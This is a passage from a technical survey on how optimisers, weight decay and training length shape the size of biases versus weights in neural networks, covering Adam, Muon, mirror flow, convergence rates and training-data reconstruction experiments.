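The largest-coordinate norm also changes how hidden biases affect the learned function. Merging two kinks that bend the same way lowers the Euclidean norm but can leave the largest-coordinate norm unchanged. The four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) from the section on learned functions give an example. Suppose the network has three hidden neurons, each with output weight 1 and bias −1. Input weights of 1, ½ and ½ give kinks at 1 and 2, each with a slope change of 1. Input weights of ⅔ for all three give one kink at 1.5 with a slope change of 2. Both networks fit the data, and the largest parameter in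 both has size 1, so the norm no longer favours the function with fewer kinks, even though it includes the biases.

### Adam with a shrinking step size

Adam, a popular optimiser for large language models, is only approximately a steepest descent method. For each parameter it keeps running averages m₁ of the derivative and m₂ of the squared derivative, and it moves the parameter by −ηm₁/√m₂. If the derivative changes slowly, m₁ is close to the derivative and √m₂ is close to its absolute value, so m₁/√m₂ is close to +1 or −1 and Adam behaves like sign gradient descent.

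Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that, under certain conditions, Adam tends to the direction of a KKT point for the largest-coordinate norm. A first-layer bias is one of the coordinates, so it can grow as large as the largest weight without increasing the norm.

The step size η must never increase, and the steps must add up to infinity, but η must shrink faster than t^(1/L − 1), where L is the network's order. For L = 1 this means only that η must tend to zero, while for L = 2 it must shrink faster than 1/√t. If η were exactly t^(1/L − 1), the parameters could grow like t^(1/L) and the margins like t, so the loss would fall by a constant factor within the period that the running averages cover. Old gradients would then remain a large part of both averages. When η decays faster, the gradient hardly changes over that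 period, and the averages stay close to it.

Gronich and Vardi assume that the network's output is continuously differentiable in the parameters, which allows squared ReLUs but not ordinary ones. They also assume that the parameters converge in direction to a point with a positive margin, that every parameter has a non-zero derivative for a short time at the start, and that old gradients fade from m₁ at least as fast as from m₂. They work in continuous time and leave out the small stability constant that practical versions of Adam add to √m₂. Their result extends to ReLU networks if the rescaled gradients of the output converge, as they do when every neuron stops switching on or off on the training examples. The ReLU networks they trained seemed to violate this condition.

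In those experiments, Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell odd from even digits in 2,048 MNIST images, until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. A normalised form of gradient descent reached the largest margins in the Euclidean norm. Adam and Signum (sign gradient descent with momentum) reached the largest margins in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a vector by its largest absolute coordinate. This held for both ordinary and squared ReLUs.

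### Adam with larger steps

Many people train with a step size that is constant or shrinks more slowly than the theorem allows. In a later paper, *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) worked out what happens when the step size is proportional to t^α.

| Step-size power α | Includes a constant step size for | Norm in the max-margin problem |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/L − 1 | No network | Largest-coordinate |
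| From 1/L − 1 to 1/L − ½ | L = 1 or 2 | Largest-coordinate, with a condition on the gradient |
| Above 1/L − ½ | L > 2 | A weighted Euclidean norm that depends on the run |

The condition in the middle row is that the gradient converges in direction and no parameter's share of it tends to zero. The two-point example meets this condition because the derivative for w stays about three times the derivative for b late in training. The condition can fail for a bias when the two classes' contributions to its derivative cancel, as they do if the inputs are at 2.5 and −2.5 and the bias starts at zero.

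In the last row, the squared norm is Σ √ωⱼ θⱼ², where ωⱼ is the sum of parameter j's squared derivatives over the whole run, with later ones scaled up to offset the falling loss. Parameters that have had large derivatives therefore count more. For a hidden neuron that is active on a single example at x = 10, the weight's derivative is always ten times the bias's, so the squared weight counts ten times as much as the squared bias. At a KKT point of this problem, the weight and the bias are equal, whereas gradient descent would make the weight ten times as large as the bias.

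With several examples, ωⱼ depends on which examples produced the largest gradients early on, so two runs on the same data can give the same bias a different ωⱼ. *Watch Your Step* proves that for deep linear networks in this regime, no fixed norm can describe where Adam ends up. In networks with one neuron per layer, changing only the starting point can move the final direction continuously over a whole region.

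In experiments with three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 MNIST images, the step-size schedule t^(−0.7) gave the largest margin in the largest-coordinate norm. A constant step size gave a small margin that fell during training.

Because of the stability constant, the Euclidean norm applies again in the very long run. Once √m₂ is much smaller than this constant, which is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, Adam divides every derivative by nearly the same number. It then behaves like gradient descent with momentum and should count first-layer biases and weights equally again. *Watch Your Step* also includes runs with the constant, stopped at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ or after a million steps. The constant made little difference for most of training. Near the end, the Euclidean margin rose, but the slower schedules still had the larger margins in the largest-coordinate norm.

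### Muon for the matrices and Adam for the biases

Muon is an optimiser for weight matrices. It averages the gradient matrix over recent steps and then sets all of the average's non-zero singular values to 1, so the update is equally strong in every direction the gradient contains. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. When Muon trains several matrices at the same step size, the norm for all of them together is the largest of their spectral norms.

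Biases form vectors, and Gronich and Vardi note that in practice Adam often trains the parameters that aren't matrices. Suppose that Muon has base step size η_M and Adam has η_A, and that both follow the same decaying schedule. Under the assumptions of their theorem for Adam, the combination tends to a KKT point for the norm

max( (η_A/η_M) · largest spectral norm, largest coordinate among the other parameters ).

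If first-layer biases are among the other parameters, each can be as large as η_A/η_M times the largest spectral norm before it affects the total, where η_A is Adam's step size and η_M is Muon's. This limit equals the largest spectral norm when the step sizes are equal, and is a tenth of it when Adam's step size is a tenth of Muon's.

In the two-point example, w is a matrix with one entry, so Muon gives it the same update as sign gradient descent with momentum. If Adam trains b, the decision boundary tends to η_A/η_M as long as this ratio is at most 3.5. For larger ratios, both constraints are active and the boundary is at 3.5. The boundary therefore depends on two step sizes that people usually choose to make training fast or stable.

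The grouping of the parameters also matters, even though the network computes the same functions either way. One could instead append the biases to the first weight matrix as an extra column and let Muon train them together. A matrix's spectral norm is at least the length of any of its columns, so limiting the norm would also limit the length of the whole bias vector. With 1,000 hidden neurons and a limit of 1, equal biases could then be at most 0.032 each. If Adam trains the biases separately at the same step size, they can all reach 1.

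Gronich and Vardi trained the first layer with Muon and the output weights with Adam. This combination reached larger margins in the hybrid norm than either optimiser alone, but the experiment didn't measure how biases behave.

These results assume that Muon sets the singular values to exactly 1. Practical versions approximate this by dividing the gradient matrix by its length plus a small constant, then applying a polynomial a few times. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that in linear classification, Muon with a fixed number of these iterations tends to the Euclidean max-margin solution if the step size is small enough. As the gradient shrinks, the constant dominates the divisor, so the polynomial's input shrinks too. The polynomial is almost linear near zero, so the update becomes nearly a multiple of the gradient.

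With the default five iterations, the polynomial multiplies small singular values by about 3.4445⁵, or 485, and the default constant is 10⁻⁷. The update is therefore close to linear only when the gradient's length is well below 10⁻⁷/485, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Wu and colleagues also show that increasing the number of iterations logarithmically during training can restore the spectral norm.

### Mirror flow

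Mirror flow is another family of methods in which the geometry of the update determines the norm. It uses a convex function R of the parameters, the potential, and the gradient of R follows the negative gradient of the loss:

d∇R(θ)/dt = −∇𝓛(θ).

If R is a sum of one-variable functions r(θᵢ), each parameter moves as in gradient flow but with a learning rate of 1/r″(θᵢ), which can change as the parameter grows. With r(θ) = ½θ², the rate is always 1, so mirror flow is gradient flow. Using a different multiple of b² for the bias gives it its own fixed learning rate. With r(θ) = |θ|³/3, the rate falls as |θ| grows. With the hyperbolic entropy potential, the rate is √(θ² + λ), which rises with |θ|.

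Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that the max-margin norm depends on the shape of the potential at large parameter values, because the parameters grow without limit. This shape is described by a function which they call the horizon function. For the potentials they study that grow like |θ|^p, with p at least 2, the horizon function is proportional to the p-th root of Σ|θᵢ|^p. For the hyperbolic entropy, it is Σ|θᵢ|.

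In the two-point example, minimising |w|^p + |b|^p puts the boundary at 3^(−1/(p−1)), which is 1/3 for p = 2, 0.58 for p = 3, and approaches 1 as p grows. The hyperbolic entropy eliminates the bias, which puts the boundary at 0. A small p favours coordinates with larger derivatives, so it disadvantages the bias here, whose input is 1 while the weight's is 3.

The potential also changes the balance between a hidden neuron's parameters. Gradient flow keeps a² − w² − b² constant. By the same rescaling argument, a potential of |θ|^p/p keeps |a|^p − |w|^p − |b|^p constant, and the hyperbolic entropy keeps √(a² + λ) − √(w² + λ) − √(b² + λ) constant. In each case, the bias term has the same sign as the input weight term.

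Two potentials with the same horizon function can take very different times to show its effect. For the hyperbolic entropy with n parameters, Jacobs and Montúfar give a bound on this time that is exponential in (√λ · n)^L, and they recommend setting λ to about 1/n² to avoid the delay. When λ was large in their experiments, the trained networks looked much like those trained by gradient descent. Their student and teacher networks had no biases, so the experiments did not test the theory's prediction about biases.

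### Why people exempt biases from weight decay

An explicit penalty can treat biases differently from weights even under plain gradient descent. For example, many people leave biases out of weight decay. *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) calls this the usual practice and reports that it makes biases much larger than weights.

*Regularization for Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter by Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), gives two reasons for leaving biases unpenalised. First, a bias controls only one variable, so leaving it unpenalised adds little variance, whereas a weight describes how two variables interact, and estimating it well requires seeing both in many conditions. Second, penalising biases can cause considerable underfitting. For example, if every target is 100 and the model has only a bias b, minimising (b − 100)² + 0.1b² gives a prediction of 90.9, although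 b = 100 would fit perfectly. Lecture slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute repeat both reasons.

The underfitting argument weakens as the penalty shrinks. In the same example, a coefficient of 0.0001 gives 99.99. Boursier and Flammarion set the argument aside because they consider only networks that fit the data exactly, where the penalty determines which fit is selected.

PyTorch applies weight decay to biases unless the user exempts them. Its documentation warns that the standard list of a model's parameters includes the biases, and shows how to put them in a separate group with a weight decay of zero. Two people who report a weight decay of 0.01 may therefore be minimising different objectives.

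Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, note that practitioners now routinely credit weight decay with stabilising training. They found that it slows the growth of the loss's sharpness (its largest curvature). In their analysis they penalised the whole parameter vector, and the textbook statistical argument for exempting biases doesn't establish whether an exemption would weaken this effect.

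### How an exemption overrides the implicit effect

For a linear classifier, adding only ½λ‖w‖² to the loss leads to the SVM with a free intercept as λ tends to zero. Let (ŵ, b̂) be the SVM's solution, with a margin of 1, and multiply it by g = log(1/λ). With n examples and the exponential loss, its total loss is at most ne^(−g) = nλ, so its objective is at most

λ(n + ½g²‖ŵ‖²).

The minimiser (w, b) of the penalised loss has an objective of at most this bound, so its loss and its penalty are each at most the bound too. The limit on the loss makes its margin at least g − log(n + ½g²‖ŵ‖²), and the limit on the penalty makes ‖w‖² at most g²‖ŵ‖² + 2n. As λ shrinks, g grows and the extra terms become negligible, so ‖w‖ divided by the margin exceeds ‖ŵ‖ by at most an amount that tends to zero. No classifier has a smaller ratio than the SVM, and the SVM's solution is unique, so the minimiser converges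 to it in direction.

In the two-point example, the boundary is at 3.5 for every λ. Since the penalty doesn't contain b, the derivative of the loss with respect to b must be zero at the minimum. The two examples must therefore have equal losses, so 10w + b = 3w − b, which gives b = −3.5w.

With λ = 0.001, the two kinds of penalty give these classifiers:

| Penalty | w | b | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
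| On w and b | 2.17 | −0.72 | 0.33 |
| On w only | 1.41 | −4.92 | 3.5 |

With the exemption, the bias becomes the larger parameter instead of the smaller one, as the pruning paper reported for neural networks. The classifiers assign different labels to every input between 0.33 and 3.5.

An unpenalised output bias has the same effect in any network. At a minimum of the penalised exponential loss, the total loss on the positive examples equals the total loss on the negative ones. For the two-layer linear network awx + b, this again puts the boundary at 3.5. If the penalty covers all three parameters, b stays close to −1/3 as λ shrinks, while aw grows, so the boundary tends to 0. Exempting the bias therefore moves the boundary further here than in the one-layer classifier.

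The same contrast appears with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. Gronich and Vardi cite a result by Xie and Li (2024) that if AdamW converges, it reaches a KKT point for minimising the loss subject to a limit on the largest coordinate. In the two-point example, applying the same limit to both parameters gives w = −b and a boundary at 1. Without decay on the bias, nothing limits b, and the loss is lowest with the boundary at 3.5.

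These solutions are reached once training has converged for a given λ. In the example with λ = 0.001 on w alone, the final approach to the boundary at 3.5 takes roughly 6,000/η gradient descent steps, so a short run can still reflect the implicit regularisation.

Exempting hidden biases from the penalty can make the learned function depend more on training, because a penalty on the weights alone is often equal for many functions, as described in the section on learned functions.

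### Removing the biases

A designer can also leave biases out of the architecture. The max-margin problem then involves only weights, but the network can represent fewer functions. In the two-point example, the boundary is at 0 under every optimiser and penalty, because wx changes sign only there.

A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(cx) = cf(x) for every positive c, at any depth, so it gives the same label to all inputs in the same direction from the origin. For example, it can't separate x = 4 from x = 1. Adding a feature that always equals 1 removes this restriction but brings back the first-layer biases. The optimiser and the penalty will treat these biases as weights unless the user separates them.

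## How much of the effect appears in finite training

The max-margin theorems describe the direction of the parameters in the limit of infinite training. Under losses with an exponential tail, the parameters approach that direction so slowly that a trained network can still be far from it. The size of a bias can then depend as much on its initial value as on the max-margin problem.

### Convergence rates for a network of order L

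Suppose that one example has the smallest margin, q, and that the parameters already point almost in their final direction. Under gradient flow on the exponential loss, q grows at the rate e^(−q)‖∇q‖². The gradient is nearly parallel to θ, so Euler's identity gives ‖∇q‖ = Lq/r, where r is the parameter norm. If γ is the normalised margin, then q = γr^L, and the growth rate becomes

dq/dt = L²γ^(2/L) q^(2−2/L) e^(−q).

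The factor e^(−q) dominates, so q grows roughly like log t. Solving for the loss, e^(−q), and for the norm gives the rates used in the section on later layers:

loss ∝ 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)) and r ∝ (log t)^(1/L).

Lyu and Li prove that these rates are tight up to constant factors, without assuming that the direction has converged. For gradient descent, t is the sum of the step sizes, so one unit of t takes 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

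Squaring t roughly doubles the margin at any depth. Doubling the norm takes longer in deeper networks, because log t has to grow by a factor of 2^L. Starting from t = 1,000, the norm doubles by about t = 10⁶ in a linear classifier, 10¹² in a two-layer network and 10⁴⁸ in a four-layer network.

The examples with the smallest margins come to dominate training fairly quickly. An example whose margin is 1.5 times the smallest has a relative influence of about 1/√t, which is 3% at t = 1,000 and 0.1% at t = 10⁶. The parameters' starting values and early changes take much longer to become negligible. If a parameter stops changing, its share of the norm shrinks only like 1/(log t)^(1/L).

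This matters for the later biases, which should become negligible if the network can separate the data without them. In that case, the output bias of a four-layer network stays bounded, so its contribution relative to the margin halves each time t is squared. Its share of the norm shrinks more slowly, halving each time t is raised to the 16th power.

### Slow convergence in a two-neuron network

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, worked out how slowly the decision boundary itself converges in the network

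f(x) = σ(w₁x + b₁) − σ(w₂x + b₂).

Gradient descent trains the two weights and two biases on x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. In the limit, w₁, b₁ and b₂ are equal and w₂ is their negative, so weights and biases have the same size. The boundary is then at 0, as far as possible from both examples. Smorodinsky and colleagues call the distance from the boundary to the nearest example the robustness margin, because moving the input by less than this can't change the predicted class of either example. They prove that, for almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5, this margin falls short of its maximum by an amount that shrinks only like 1/log t.

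As they point out, slow growth of the parameters doesn't by itself imply this result, because the biases could still move the boundary quickly. To see why they don't, suppose that both biases start at zero and that w₁ is positive and w₂ negative. Each neuron is active on only one example, and that example's input has size 1, so the neuron's weight and bias change by equal amounts. The boundary is at

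(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator tends to half the sum of the starting weights, which is almost never exactly zero, while the denominator grows only like log t.

For w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 at the start, gradient flow on the average loss has an exact solution:

| Training time t | Boundary | b₁ relative to w₁ | b₂ relative to the size of w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
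| 50 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 10⁶ | 0.063 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 10¹² | 0.034 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The boundary starts at zero, the best place, then moves away and returns so slowly that it is back within 0.01 of zero only at about t = 4 × 10⁴². The biases are also slow to reach their final size. At t = 1,000, one is 40% as large as its weight and the other is 75% as large, although the max-margin problem treats the two neurons identically.

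Smorodinsky and colleagues ran gradient descent from 10,000 random starts with the biases set to zero, and 2,368 runs reached a small loss. In more than 10% of those 2,368 runs, the difference between the biases settled at a size of at least 1, which is its limit in the example above.

They conclude that gradient descent can't reach the best robustness margin efficiently, and they think larger networks are highly unlikely to converge faster. But they prove the result only for this network, and the shortfall isn't necessarily large. In the example, the robustness margin never drops below 0.86 of its maximum.

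### Lyu and Li's experiments

Lyu and Li tested whether the normalised margin rises in networks of a more practical size, trained by stochastic gradient descent. On MNIST, they used a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They compared a version with biases in every layer to one with biases only in the first layer, which made it homogeneous of order 4. All biases in these networks started at zero. On CIFAR-10, they compared the same two versions of a VGG-type network with 13 convolutional layers and one fully connected layer.

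With ten classes, the margin on an image is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Lyu and Li divided the smallest margin by the product of the layers' norms because, without biases after the first layer, scaling one layer's parameters scales the output by the same factor. They counted the first layer's biases as part of its weights and left all later biases out of the norms.

At a constant learning rate of 0.01, both MNIST networks fitted the training set after about 100 epochs (passes through the data). Their normalised margins kept rising after that, but had reached only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs.

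To speed this up, Lyu and Li set the learning rate to α divided by the average loss after the previous epoch. The curvature of the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the loss, so larger steps become safe as the loss falls. They multiplied α by about 1.15 after an epoch that lowered the loss; otherwise, they divided it by about 1.07 and ran the epoch again. This brought the normalised margin to about 1.2 × 10⁻³ after 10,000 epochs, nearly seven times as high as with the constant rate. The margins of the two CIFAR-10 networks also rose under both schedules.

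Lyu and Li give detailed figures for the MNIST network with first-layer biases only, trained with the loss-based learning rate:

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.50 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.30 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 1.18 × 10⁻³ | 99.1% |

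By the rates above, reaching the final loss with a constant learning rate would take more than 10⁸⁷⁰ steps. Yet the norms grew by only about 30% per layer between epochs 935 and 10,000. Over that period, the unnormalised margin grew about 7.3-fold, judging by the loss, and the normalised margin grew 2.6-fold, so the product of the four layers' norms roughly tripled.

The normalised margin rose 21-fold over the whole table, but robustness improved less and test accuracy did not improve. Lyu and Li used a standard attack to find how far they had to change each image before the network misclassified it. On test images, the five networks were almost equally robust to changes of length below about 0.2. For larger changes, robustness improved up to epoch 935, after which the improvement was small or absent at some lengths. Lyu and Li suggest that the outputs may also have become more sensitive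 to the input during training, which would offset part of the gain in margin.

### What the experiments show about biases

The normalised margin still rose in networks with biases in every layer, even though these biases break the homogeneity that Lyu and Li's proof requires. A later theorem by Cai and colleagues covers such networks under gradient flow once the loss is low enough.

The rising margin doesn't show that the later biases became negligible, because the calculation leaves them out of the norms. In the two-layer linear network awx + b with examples at 4 and 1, for instance, the output bias grows to dominate the norm, yet the margin divided by the sizes of a and w alone settles at 1.5. Lyu and Li also plotted the margin divided by the whole parameter norm to the power L. This rose too, but the total norm can't show how much of it comes from biases.

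The experiments also don't show whether training treats first-layer biases like weights, because both versions had those biases, and Lyu and Li merged them with the first layer's weights before measuring its norm.

### Rounding errors

Rounding errors would prevent most training runs from reaching the losses in the table, even with many more steps. The standard cross-entropy calculation adds small exponentials to 1 and takes the logarithm. Once the correct class's score is far enough above the others, the sum rounds to 1 and the computed loss is exactly zero. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this softmax collapse.

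*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) measured when limited numerical precision begins to disrupt training in a small transformer learning modular addition. With the loss computed in the 16-bit format bfloat16, training stalled when the correct answer's score led by about 5.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, the loss spiked repeatedly at a lead of about 16.6, equivalent to a loss of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. All the losses in Lyu and Li's table are below that level. Lyu and Li avoided the problem by calculating each loss relative to the loss after the previous epoch.

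### Reconstructing training images from the parameters

Another kind of experiment tests whether trained parameters approximately satisfy the KKT equation, θ = Σ λᵢyᵢ∇f(θ; xᵢ), in which each gradient depends on a training input. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) instead took the parameters of a trained network as given and searched for inputs and multipliers that satisfy the equation.

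Most of their networks had three fully connected layers, with 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer and biases only in the first. In the main experiments, they trained each network on 500 images, either CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles or MNIST digits labelled odd or even. Full-batch gradient descent ran for a million epochs, until the loss was of order 10⁻⁶. The search recovered dozens of images that closely resembled training images. The good reconstructions were of images on or near the margin, as expected, since λᵢ is zero for the others.

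Recovering so many specific images would be hard to explain if the equation were badly wrong. Long training was not essential, since networks trained for 10,000 epochs gave reconstructions of similar quality, at losses of 0.004 on CIFAR-10 and 0.014 on MNIST.

The starting values mattered more. Haim and colleagues drew the first layer's weights with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁴ and found that standard starting values gave weaker reconstructions, even from networks trained on 10 or 50 images. They conjecture that small starting values speed up convergence to the KKT direction, as Moroshko and colleagues proved for diagonal linear networks.

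This is only weak evidence about biases. Each parameter supplies one equation, and only 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 network's roughly 4.1 million parameters are biases, so the search could succeed even if the equations for the biases were wrong. Haim and colleagues also recovered good images from one network with biases in all its hidden layers. That would make sense if the later biases had become negligible, but they measured the quality of the images, not the size of the biases.

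*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to more classes, other losses and convolutional networks. Networks trained from small starting weights on 500 CIFAR-10 images yielded 101 good reconstructions with ten classes and 40 with two.

For networks with standard starting values, they needed weight decay. If the penalty is ½λ‖θ‖², then wherever the gradient of the penalised loss is zero,

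θ = −(1/λ) Σ ℓ′ᵢ∇f(θ; xᵢ),

where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. This has the same form as the KKT equation but holds for any differentiable network and loss, homogeneous or not. Reconstructions from networks trained with weight decay are therefore evidence about the explicit penalty, not about implicit regularisation. The penalty also covers every parameter, so it treats biases and weights alike by design.

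Buzaglo and colleagues suggest that reconstruction otherwise fails from standard starting values because the parameters may still be far from the direction of a KKT point, even after a million steps and with a tiny gradient. If so, how much of the limiting behaviour appears in practice depends heavily on the scale of the starting weights.

But a failed reconstruction can have other causes. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) notes that the theory behind the method is incomplete and that the equation may not identify the true training examples. *ImpMIA* (2025), which uses the KKT conditions to judge whether a given image was in the training set, reports that earlier successful reconstructions were limited to a few thousand examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks.

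### Measurements of biases in trained networks

The most direct test would track the norms of the biases and weights in each layer during training and compare them with the predictions. No published study appears to have done this, but two made related measurements.

*Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021) measured trained biases in fully connected residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. The size of the biases followed the same power law in the number of layers as the size of the weights. The comparison is between trained networks of different depths, so it doesn't show how the share of the biases changes during training.

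Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, compared gradients instead of parameters. They trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, varying how strongly the optimiser rescales each parameter's update by its past gradients. They then divided the norm of the weights' gradient by the norm of the gradient for biases and similar parameters. At the end of training, this ratio ranged from about 18 to 565, and stronger rescaling gave lower ratios.

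These ratios don't mean that a typical weight has a much larger gradient than a typical bias. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but fewer than 10,000 biases and normalisation parameters, so the ratio would be between 30 and 50 even if every parameter had a gradient of the same size. A large gradient also doesn't imply a large parameter, since successive updates can cancel.

Setting the later biases to zero at several points in training and measuring how much the margins change would be a more sensitive test of the prediction about these biases than comparing norms. If the output biases in Lyu and Li's network with biases in every layer had stopped changing by epoch 935, and its weights had grown as they did in the other version, the output biases' share of the norm would have fallen by less than a quarter by epoch 10,000. Their contribution relative to the margin would have fallen about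 sevenfold.
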